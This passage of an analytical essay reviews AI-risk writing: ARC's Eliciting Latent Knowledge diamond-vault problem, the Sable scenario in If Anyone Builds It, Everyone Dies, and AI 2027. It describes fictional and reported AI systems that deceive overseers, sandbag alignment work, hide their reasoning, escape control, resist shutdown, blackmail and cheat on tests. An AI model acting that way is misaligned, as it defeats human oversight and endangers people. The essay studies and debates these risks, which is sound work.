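Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, and suggested two remedies. One is to reward the forecaster according to how well the patient does, which is close to the intern's proposal because somebody has to decide what counts as doing well. The other is to correct the score for how unpredictable the result was. The 50% and 95% election forecasts would then tie, but the correction has to be estimated from repeated results, which a single election doesn't provide.

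All of these theorems assume that the machine tries to maximize its score. They explain the intern's fear well, but they don't apply to the end of the story, where training produces a machine with goals of its own.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It operates a vault full of devices too complicated for people to follow, and people check on the diamond through a camera. The AI learns to predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the vault carries out a sequence if the predicted video looks good to people. But a thief could take the diamond and hang a photograph of it in front of the camera. People would still see a diamond, but the AI may well know about the photograph, since it has to predict the video.

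Developers could train an extra part of the AI, called the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" But people can grade its answers only in cases where they think they know what happened, and two very different reporters could do well on those cases. A direct translator reports the information the AI has, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

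| What happens | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It's there | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It's gone | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief swaps it for a photograph | It's there | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

If training contains only cases like the first two, both reporters get full marks, just as a program that heads for green doors gets full marks in a maze where every exit is green. If training also includes cases like the third, the direct translator loses marks for telling the truth, because people mark "It's there" as correct.

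### A builder and a breaker

The report is organized as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes how training could produce a human simulator anyway. The builder then changes the proposal to deal with that case, and the breaker looks for another.

One proposal is to give the people who mark the answers more cameras and clever AI assistants. The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate these better-informed people, and that a thief with better technology could fool them too. The builder might then penalize complicated reporters, hoping that a reporter that reads off what the AI knows can be simpler than one that imitates a person's reasoning. The breaker imagines an AI whose concepts are so unlike ours that translating them requires a more complicated reporter than imitating a person does. Penalizing slow reporters fails similarly, because the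 AI's model of the world might be so large that finding the diamond in it takes longer than simulating a human.

The breaker doesn't need to show that any of this is likely. Christiano and his co-authors wanted a method that would work however training turned out, so one possible failure was enough to reject a proposal. The conjunction rule, which makes detailed stories poor forecasts, therefore doesn't count against a detailed counterexample. Like Feynman with his hairy ball, the breaker builds a case from someone else's conditions and checks whether the conclusion holds. People also test policies by writing scenarios in which the policies fail, but the likelihood of the scenario usually matters there.

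This way of working is fast because researchers can rule out a proposal in an afternoon without training a model. It also lets outsiders take part. When ARC offered prizes for new proposals in early 2022, it received 197 and paid out $274,000. The disadvantage is that the game treats a method that would fail only in bizarre circumstances the same as one that would fail every time. A company choosing between two imperfect methods would want to know how likely each is to fail.

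### Where the problem stands

Nobody has solved the problem in the general form that ARC posed. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one large family of methods can't guarantee an honest AI. In these methods, developers judge a system only by its behavior and have no preference between systems that perform equally well. Training may then produce a system that simulates whoever marks the answers, even if every mark in training was correct. If the marker makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, as people do with the photograph, every fully capable system will simulate the marker.

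Their example uses computer code instead of a vault. A system learns from an engineer's labels to classify code as correct or incorrect. It may learn to recognize correct code or to predict the engineer's label, and these give different answers only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem describes what training may produce but does not establish how often this happens. It also does not rule out methods that look inside the system, as much of the experimental work does. According to the survey in *Split Personality Training* (2026), researchers have recovered correct answers from the internal activity of language models that were giving wrong ones. The paper's own method trains a second personality that can access the model's internal state and report on it. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong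 or evasive.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fit a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover the secrets was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use a model's ability to simulate its judges. During training, the developers vary how good the evaluator is and tell the model how good it is. Afterwards, they ask the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator.

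Researchers need to know the right answers to measure success in experiments like these, and they often planted those answers themselves. The owner of the vault doesn't know them. A method that works 78.3% of the time would be very useful, but the owner still couldn't tell whether a particular answer was one of the failures.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reused its diamond story in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, but the goal there is to notice when the diamond appears on camera for an unusual reason. Normally it appears because it is in the vault. A photograph held in front of the camera would produce the same picture for a different reason, and someone who understood the AI's prediction well enough could spot the difference. They might not need to know how the AI represents a diamond.

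### What the vault shows and hides

People can state the problem without the vault story. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which introduces the group's own project, says that if AI systems know things we don't, we can't be sure of recovering the information. That is clear, but it doesn't explain why rewarding true answers isn't enough. The photograph in the vault story does, because a reporter that repeats what people fooled by the photograph would believe can earn every reward for a true answer that an honest reporter earns.

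A diamond is also unusually easy to ask about, because it is either in the vault or not, and everyone agrees what the word means. The 2021 report rejected several proposals because an AI's concepts might not match ours. Friedl and colleagues explicitly set that possibility aside by assuming that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question is about the value of one of them. Experiments with planted secrets also use facts that people can easily put into words.

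I doubt the vault story is the main cause of this, since researchers tend to start with the simpler case anyway. But the story does make the simpler case look like the whole problem. The owner of a diamond can always open the vault and look, whereas someone who asks an AI whether its plan for the economy will leave people worse off may not be able to check the answer even afterwards.

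## The parables and the extinction scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Demski and ARC wrote their stories mainly for other researchers. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill every human, and that countries should agree by treaty not to build one.

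The first six chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argue for the claim in its title. Chapters 7 to 9 tell how a fictional AI called Sable ends humanity, and the remaining chapters cover why current safety plans would fail and what governments should do. Nearly every chapter outside the Sable story opens with a parable. A reader can check how much a chapter's argument depends on its parable by removing the parable and seeing what argument is left.

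### A game between gods

In one parable, each god has made a kind of creature and wants it to dominate the planet. Two million years ago, the god of the hominids announces that the game is nearly won. The others are baffled, because hominids have no armor, claws or poison. The redwood-god objects that nobody can think their way into orbit, since a creature would need a metabolism that makes rocket fuel. A bacteria-god adds that brains haven't been much of an advantage so far, and that some of the players have been playing for billions of years. Scott Alexander quotes the scene at length in his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten.

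*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the parable to argue that intelligence can make up for the lack of almost any other strength, so a machine more intelligent than people could defeat them. Apart from the gods, everything in the story happened, so it isn't fictional evidence. The redwood-god's argument sounds reasonable but turned out to be wrong. One true case like this is enough to answer someone who says a mind without hands or weapons could never be dangerous.

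The hominid example isn't enough to show that the smarter side always wins, or how quickly. The hominids took two million years, and there were a great many of them. Clara Collier, a critic of the book, argues that taking over the world involves problems that intelligence alone may not solve. Biologists told her that the kind of bioengineering in such stories would take many slow rounds of real experiments.

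The book's opening chapters also make the argument without the parable about gods. Machines have advantages over brains in speed and memory, and chess and Go programs kept improving after they reached the human level, which is reason to expect machines to become smarter than people. The main evidence that being smarter would put them in charge is still human history, with or without the parable.

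### What an alien would expect people to eat

Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", has a dialogue between two aliens watching Earth. Yudkowsky's best-known example of the chapter's point is about food. An alien who knew that evolution had trained human taste buds to seek out energy might predict that people would love bear fat covered in honey and salt, but it would not predict ice cream. Someone who knows how an AI was trained may be equally wrong about what it will want.

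A LessWrong user later ate the bear fat and reported that it was "surprisingly good". This slightly supports the alien's prediction, which was wrong about which foods people would eat but right that they would like fat, sugar and salt. Artificial sweetener is a better example for the chapter because it gives people the sweet taste without the energy that led them to like sweetness.

The chapter then describes a chatbot named Mink, which a company, Galvanic, trains to keep users chatting. Yudkowsky and Soares tell several versions of what Mink does once it is superintelligent. In the simplest, it wants exactly what Galvanic trained it for, so it keeps people in cages and makes them chat with delight all day. In a version with one minor complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the human ones. In another, strange strings of text please it more than any conversation, as opioids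 can please people more than ordinary pleasures do. In the last, it somehow comes to prefer angry partners.

These vignettes explain where the machine's goal came from, which the paperclip story doesn't. The version with caged users illustrates a failure of outer alignment, and the others illustrate failures of inner alignment. Because the versions differ in only one respect, readers can see which changes don't affect the outcome. However, all of them assume that Mink becomes powerful enough to get whatever it wants and pursues its goal to an extreme.

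Apart from the stories about the aliens and Mink, the chapter's argument is an analogy with evolution that critics have attacked. Natural selection favored people who had many descendants, but it produced people who join monasteries, use contraception or try to discover quantum gravity. Nobody could have predicted this from the "training goal" of reproduction.

Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, object that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. They think training is more like a child's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

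A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay replies that developers have access to every connection in a network but can't choose what each one should do. They pick a fairly simple score, and a fixed rule makes all the adjustments. The commenter points out that such a score and rule would fit easily into DNA. Both sides have a point. Fine adjustment makes a network match its training examples very closely, which evolution could not do. But it doesn't determine what the network will do where the examples fit two different goals, as with the program that learned to head for green doors instead of exits.

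Barnett and his co-authors also count about 800 words on the aliens and more than 1,400 on Mink in Chapter 4, and say the chapter contains almost no research on real AI systems. Real examples were available, such as a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a target but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Another commenter on the EA Forum cites it to argue that MIRI deserves no credit for foreseeing problems that others had already published. The experiment would also have made a decent opening for the chapter, although it illustrates a badly chosen reward, which is the easier half of what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to explain.

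### Sable

Sable is another of Galvanic's AIs, and it thinks better the more chips it runs on. One night, the engineers leave it working on hard mathematics problems for sixteen hours. It realizes that it could do more with more freedom, and it starts to think in a way that Galvanic's safeguards don't recognize. It hides this, gets a copy of itself out of the company's control, and gathers money and human helpers. Then it causes a pandemic. People desperate for treatments give AI more and more computers and authority, until Sable no longer needs humans and they die.

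For most of the story, Sable avoids making itself superintelligent because it faces an alignment problem of its own and isn't sure that a smarter version would keep its goals.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story is an illustration of how the future could go, not a prediction. They set it close to the present because a later date would have required more invented details, and each is another chance to be wrong, as the conjunction rule implies. They expect the real future to be much stranger, full of events that nobody would accept in a novel, and call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

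Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's choices make things harder for Sable. According to *Part II*, the supplement's index of questions about the story, Galvanic is fairly careful because Sable needed a challenge. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they wanted an especially slow and understandable course of events. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself, and skipped from the first chapter of the story to the last. But they describe the ending as their best guess at what is physically possible, so not all of the story is mere illustration.

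Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nearly all routes lead to human extinction. They admit that ten or a hundred stories would show this better than one, and sketch three other beginnings. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces a much more general AI. In another, progress stalls for about a decade before somebody finds a better method. In the third, nothing dramatic happens until an ordinary day when AI systems working together could, for the first time, push humanity aside. All three also require an AI that wants something people don't, so telling more stories can't make up for doubts about that step. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept this, because they write that their case rests on the arguments in Part I, not on the details of the story.

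Yudkowsky and Soares invite readers who aren't persuaded to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. This is a good exercise because the reader has to build the example, as Feynman did with his hairy ball, but it won't settle much between opponents. Barnett would presumably write a story in which companies notice each problem and fix it in the next version, and Yudkowsky and Soares would call that unrealistic for the reasons in Part I.

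### Sable in forty minutes

AI in Context, the video team of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, retold the story in a 40-minute video that also covers the book's arguments. The video's page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to several critiques of the book, including Mechanize's. It also links to a list of differences between the book's Sable scenario and the team's version, with page numbers for the book.

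The list has eight changes and gives two reasons for them. The team needed a simpler plot, so the video has no long list of mathematics problems and no successive waves of the pandemic. It also wanted an AI more like current ones. Three of the changes affect the argument most:

| In the book | In the video | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sable reasons in long lists of numbers | It reasons in words | No new technology needed, but people could read its thoughts |
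| It is one mind spread across 200,000 chips | It runs as many separate copies | Closer to real systems, but the copies have to cooperate |
| It shapes its next round of training by what it thinks | It retrains itself directly | Easier to follow, but probably easier to catch |

AI in Context says it wanted to show that a more capable version of existing technology might be dangerous enough, not to criticize the book's realism. A reader of the book could reasonably wonder whether the danger depends on Sable's unusual design. The second story removes most of that design and keeps the outcome, which gives the video some value beyond summary.

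The drawback is that the writers lose the book's explanation of why the safeguards fail. In the book, Galvanic has trained its AIs not to escape and checked its methods on earlier models. These methods stop working because Sable starts thinking in concepts that nobody designed the alarms for. The book compares this to the difference between folk theory and science. The list of the team's changes includes this explanation, so the video needs another reason for Galvanic to miss the warning signs.

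One of the omitted details has slightly dated the book. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, Sable deliberately leaves the Riemann hypothesis unsolved because solving it would attract attention, but AI systems helped prove it in November 2026. The general argument doesn't depend on this detail, which is a good reason to leave it out.

### What reviewers made of the parables

James Ball disliked the parables most, writing in *The end is nigh*, a review for The Spectator, that they have "all the verve and depth of a school play about road safety" (Ball, 2025). He also noticed that in story after story, skeptics scoff at a wiser and more worried character shortly before they die horribly. This complaint is stronger than the one about style, because an author who writes both sides of a dialogue can make the skeptic as foolish as the plot requires, and a reader may come away thinking that doubt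 itself is foolish. The first parable handles this better, since its gods raise objections that a sensible observer could have made.

The *Book Review* in Transformer, a publication about AI, found the parables "often effective at conveying the point but needlessly self-referential". Its example is the opening of the gods' game, which assures readers that nothing like this ever happened, "it being just a parable". The review also criticized the book for rushing through technical ideas while spending five pages on how nuclear reactors work and what went wrong at Chernobyl. Another review, excerpted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), complained that the parables "sometimes read like gibberish".

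Other reviewers enjoyed them. Alexander called them cute and thought the book explained misalignment remarkably well. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review on the EA Forum, praised the writing throughout, including the dialogues, but rejected the claim in the book's title when Yudkowsky and Soares state it without qualification. Kirkus Reviews praised the scenarios for making "the unimaginable feel real". Yudkowsky and Soares hoped for this effect, but it had worried Yudkowsky in 2007, when he wrote that a film can stay in people's minds without their believing it. Reviewers can report only their own reactions, and a survey at a Harvard book event is one of the few attempts to ask an audience about theirs.

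### Whether the story assumes its conclusion

Alexander liked the Sable scenario much less than the parables. He had worked on *AI 2027*, a rival scenario, and he preferred its duller plot, in which companies gradually hand over control because doing so is profitable. His main objection is to the new technique that makes Sable smarter when it runs on more chips. Most people who worry about AI expect many systems to improve over years, whereas MIRI tends to expect one system to become dangerous suddenly. In the story, the invented technique produces the sudden change that the two sides disagree about. He says Yudkowsky and Soares should argue that such a technique is likely if they believe it is, and that otherwise they have rigged the story.

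Clara Collier made a similar complaint about the whole book in *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, where she wrote that it is full of examples that "don't quite make sense". For example, the book uses Sydney, the early Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage and flew into a rage when it failed, to illustrate AI growing into alien shapes. Collier thinks a jealous ex is a very human figure, and notes that developers have since made such outbursts very rare. The book also compares optimistic AI developers to alchemists with grand philosophical principles, but she says real alchemists' writings are painfully specific and read like lab notes.

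Her larger point is that the book uses facts about current AI only when they help its argument. The book stresses that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and gives this as a reason to expect strange goals. But Yudkowsky already expected strange goals in 2006, when he assumed people would write AI systems by hand.

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who wrote the novel *Red Heart*, answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). She had written that the book depends on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly and repeatedly makes itself smarter. Harms pointed out that Sable, the book's fictional AI, doesn't go through one until it already controls the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares arranged the plot this way to show that their argument doesn't need an explosion. Harms also compared superintelligence to an asteroid that people have only one chance to deflect, even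 if experience with earlier spacecraft helps them.

In the comments, Collier agreed that she had overstated the part about an explosion. She still thought the story needed a sharp break between Sable and earlier systems, because the lessons people learned from those systems turn out not to help. The story repeatedly calls Galvanic's safeguards clever tricks and has them fail against something deeper. Collier replied that "this is a parable, not an argument". Whether a safeguard holds depends on the safeguard and the AI, and calling the safeguard shallow and the AI deep doesn't show that the safeguard would fail.

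Another commenter objected that Collier had misread the story. Galvanic's engineers built Sable to reason in numbers, so Sable didn't invent this overnight, and earlier models had already thought about avoiding retraining. Collier accepted the correction about the engineers but said that Sable still develops a new way of thinking that its makers can't follow. Both had read the story closely and still disagreed about whether it describes a sudden break, which is a problem because the story is meant to make an argument clear.

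A third commenter offered a better example, in which an earnest AI has a humorless overseer that reads all its thoughts in plain English. The AI develops a sense of humor and starts using sarcasm. The overseer can still read every word but no longer understands what the AI means. The example shows only that a safeguard could fail, but it explains how that could happen without any new technology or sudden leap in ability. It would also have suited the video. Collier's remaining objection was to the word "everyone" in the title and the certainty behind it, and Harms largely agreed with her. He wrote that the book doesn't provide an argument that death is certain, and that he hoped it would persuade people that the danger is serious enough to act on.

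### Stories in place of evidence

The most severe criticism comes from Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize, who say the book's claims are hard to identify because Yudkowsky and Soares offer allegories where they should state premises and cite evidence. They compare the method to theology and say the theory explains whatever happens but predicts nothing.

*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by the LessWrong user S.K., goes through the Mechanize essay almost line by line. It restates the book's first six chapters in about a sentence each, without the parables. Chapter 4, for example, becomes the claim that an AI's goals will at best match what training rewarded, not what its developers were trying to instill. This is a fairly good answer to the complaint that the book has no identifiable claims. But S.K. had to extract those claims, and calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an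 unfortunate quirk that makes the arguments look worse than they are.

The complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares do list real incidents in their online supplement, including Claude models that cheated on coding tasks or used blackmail in a test, and a version of the chatbot Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". They say these incidents are just what one would expect if AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors answer that cheating, blackmail and antisemitism are all human behavior. S.K. mentions a stranger case, in which GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it online.

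Somebody else asked why the drives need to be alien, since a selfish superintelligent human would be dangerous too. This may well be right, but it is a different argument from the book's.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its goals, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and his co-authors object that one could dismiss anybody's good behavior this way, for example by suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

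It is reasonable, within limits, to count bad behavior as stronger evidence than good behavior. Suppose incidents like those on the list were 80% likely by 2025 if AI systems have alien drives, and 40% likely if it is easy to make them nice. Seeing the incidents then doubles the odds of alien drives. Not seeing them would have cut those odds to a third, because their absence would have been 20% likely if AI systems have alien drives and 60% likely if they are easy to make nice. Anyone who counts the incidents as evidence for alien drives has to agree that their absence would have been evidence against them. Yudkowsky taught this rule in the Sequences.

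### Testing one claim

In chapter 4, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the preferences of a mature AI will be complicated, "practically impossible to predict", and almost certain to conflict with ours, however developers train it. This claim is definite enough to test, and it rests on the simpler one in the chapter's title, that training produces preferences nobody intended. Each part of the argument could be wrong in a different way.

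| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training produces unintended preferences | Models prefer only what developers tried to reward |
| Nobody can predict them | They follow from the training, or one model's preferences reveal another's |
| A mature AI's preferences will conflict with ours | A superintelligence that leaves people well off |

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) supports the first claim. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues gave 20 language models pairs of tasks and made them perform the ones they chose. The models avoided long versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more than long versions of creative ones. They also avoided real-estate work and questions whose honest answers the asker wouldn't want to hear. Nearly all of them most preferred questions that let them write what they write when left to themselves. Typically, a model would pick its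 favorite kind of question over its least favorite about 97% of the time.

The researchers argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. For instance, developers often reward models for doing tedious work. The preferences were also stronger in more capable models, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. The researchers use "preference" to mean only a stable tendency to choose something, so the findings don't show that the models have feelings or long-term plans.

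The evidence supported the second claim less well. Models from different companies had similar preferences among questions, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models' rankings. Someone who had studied a few models could have predicted much about another's preferences, although agreement was weaker for longer work tasks. Some preferences match what developers reward, such as preferring questions where the model can help a lot. Barnett and his co-authors would also have predicted roughly the dislike of tedium, since they expect AI systems to have humanlike drives.

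A smaller case supports both sides. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company eventually found that the reward it used to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to favor answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

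Nobody intended or predicted this, so it fits the chapter's title well. But the cause was simple once OpenAI looked for it, and the company removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and still had the habit, so OpenAI told it not to mention goblins in its coding tool. This resembles the process of finding and fixing problems that Barnett and his co-authors rely on. However, a preference that a model had learned to conceal would be a much harder test, because the goblins were easy to notice and the model had no reason to hide them.

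At least one critic of the book has treated its claims as testable. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must want anything. The reposted review adds a finding from Anthropic that counts against this argument. Models grading transcripts gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but 3% of the time when told that a *good* grade would. If this is a preference, it is a kind one, but it also made the models grade dishonestly.

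None of this bears on the third claim. Barnett and his co-authors point out that people rarely catch AI systems plotting against humanity, which they would expect to see if the theory were true. S.K. replies that no current system could take over or survive without people, so it would have nothing to gain by trying. That is a fair reply, but it makes good behavior today very weak evidence for or against the claim. A friendly superintelligence would refute the claim, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would survive that test. An earlier test would need a forecast about weaker systems, for example that repairs like OpenAI's will fail more often as models become more capable.

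## AI 2027 and the dated scenario as a forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares called their story about Sable an illustration, whereas *AI 2027*, the scenario that Scott Alexander preferred, was meant to predict the future. The nonprofit AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 onward, at first in steps of several months and then month by month, with figures for its computing power, revenue and speed of research. Readers can compare the scenario with what actually happens, which they can't do with the paperclip maximizer or the Outcome Pump.

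### From a workshop to a website

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had tried something similar in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He complained that authors write most stories backwards, choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, whereas real events run forward and aren't designed to entertain. So, for a workshop on future histories, he wrote the most realistic account of 2022 he could, took it as given, and went on to 2023. He intended to continue until AI had transformed the world, but when he introduced *AI 2027* on the Alignment Forum, he admitted that he had "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

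His method guards against choosing events for their drama, but the conjunction rule still applies because each year's predictions assume that those for all the earlier years came true.

The 2021 scenario held up well. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo foresaw models that reason in writing before they answer, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander lists some misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected the export controls in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. This is a good record, but Alexander helped write the sequel, AI 2027, and people might never have heard of the 2021 scenario if it had done badly.

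Kokotajlo wrote the content of *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They worked forward to an ending, discarded the draft and wrote another. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out events from April 2027. By then, an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any person, and China has stolen it. The team starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that is close to a robust prediction. The games end in many ways, occasionally in a world war. Alexander rewrote the final text, and his co-authors credit him with "the fun parts".

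### How Agent-4 goes wrong

OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. A speed of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week with these systems as it would in a week and a half without them.

| Date in the story | Newest system | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
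| June 2027 | Agent-3, in hundreds of thousands of copies | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | 50 |

In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and the theft keeps DeepCent, China's leading AI company, within a few months of OpenBrain. In March, OpenBrain's systems start to reason in long lists of numbers that people can't read. The safety team trains Agent-3 to be honest and catches it lying less and less often. The team can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying, which is the same difficulty that the owner of ARC's diamond vault has.

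OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mainly to succeed at hard tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but where nobody can check the answers, it rewards whatever looks honest. Agent-4 comes to want to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Kokotajlo and his colleagues suggest how this failure of inner alignment could happen. At first the model gathers information and resources because they help it do its job. Working out each time why it needs them takes effort, so training gradually removes that step, and the model ends up wanting them for their own sake.

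Unlike the short version of the paperclip story, this account lets a reader follow how the goal arose and dispute a particular step. But refuting one step wouldn't refute the authors' general view. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that they tried to make the broad outlines, including the date and the misalignment, match what they thought most likely, but then had to fill in details that were each unlikely. He recalled giving Agent-4's particular kind of goal a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%".

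In the story, researchers notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on alignment, as if it had been putting some effort into doing that work badly. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

### Two endings from one vote

In the first ending the AI Futures Project wrote, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. The authors wanted to avoid a machine that can talk anybody into anything, so Agent-5 gains power mostly by giving officials excellent advice. It secretly makes a deal with China's AI that people mistake for a peace treaty. In mid-2030, the system the two AIs built together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories.

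The other ending begins with a 6–4 vote to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, questions the copies separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and returns to models that reason in English. The first of these models is still misaligned, but researchers can read its thoughts and see how different kinds of training affect its goals. They have an aligned model by January 2028 and a superintelligence by April. People stay in charge, but a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the most powerful AI.

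Kokotajlo's complaint about stories written backwards applies to this second ending. He and his co-authors found it harder to write because they were aiming for a good outcome from a difficult starting point. They insist that it isn't a recommendation. The good outcome depends both on the committee's vote and on researchers being able to solve alignment in about three months once they can read a model's reasoning, but the story's structure suggests that the vote decides everything.

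### What a date adds

*AI 2027* justifies its detail mainly by arguing that claims about the future are often too vague to be wrong. "AI will speed up AI research" will probably be true at some point, but the scenario's prediction that AI will make this research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 could turn out false. Its authors also found that writing the whole story made them notice questions they had missed. They offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed their minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

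Their blog later published a variation by Steven Veld, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. That would weaken the committee considerably, because stopping one company's AI would leave two others running.

Some parts of the story are harder to check than others, even with dates attached. AI 2027 bases its forecast through 2026 largely on extending existing trends, and warns that the forecast becomes much less certain in 2027, when AI begins to transform AI research. For later events, it compares forecasting to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. The alignment argument depends mostly on these later events, so if a real company's revenue in 2026 matches OpenBrain's, that is very little evidence about whether training for success teaches a model to hide its goals.

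### The likeliest year and the median

The title led many people to think the authors were confident about 2027. It was the year they considered most likely for AGI, an AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Their median, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, was later. Some invented numbers show how both can be true:

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Chance it has arrived by then |
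|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 16% | 22% |
| 2028 | 13% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later or never (no single year above 7%) | 47% | |

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but gives a 78% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of that year. The forecaster's median is 2030. A reporter who remembers only "2027" and then hears the median may report a three-year delay, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

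Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead complained about this mistake in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026). They wrote that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other newspapers had compared the year they once thought most likely with a new estimate based on a median. Some articles had also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. The three accepted part of the blame because they hadn't made their old medians easy to find. They had added a note about the difference to the top of *AI 2027* in November 2025.

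The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, as the same post shows:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when they began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when they published | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started writing but had moved to 2028 by the time it published. Moving a long story by a year takes more work than changing a number, because the writer has to revise events that depend on one another. Two more updates to the forecasts have appeared on the project's blog in 2026. The first, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", was posted in April.

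### The curve behind the dates

The team published a mathematical model of its timelines alongside the story. In June 2025 titotal, the physicist who had examined Yudkowsky's falling apple, wrote a long critique of the model. One of the main targets was an assumption about how fast time horizons grow. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR had found that time horizons on coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. One version of the model assumed each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

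The forecast depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on what AI systems can do today. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the second takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24. Infinitely many doublings would take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total, at which point the time horizon is infinite. On this curve, AI systems that start with 15-minute tasks reach tasks that take a month of work in about 25 months. If they had started with 15-*second* tasks, they would need about 32 months, so being sixty times worse at the start delays them by only seven months. With a steady doubling every four months, the delay would be about two years.

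There is a reasonable argument for a curve of this kind. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project without learning much more, so later doublings may well be easier. But this doesn't show that 10% is the right figure or that the speedup had already begun.

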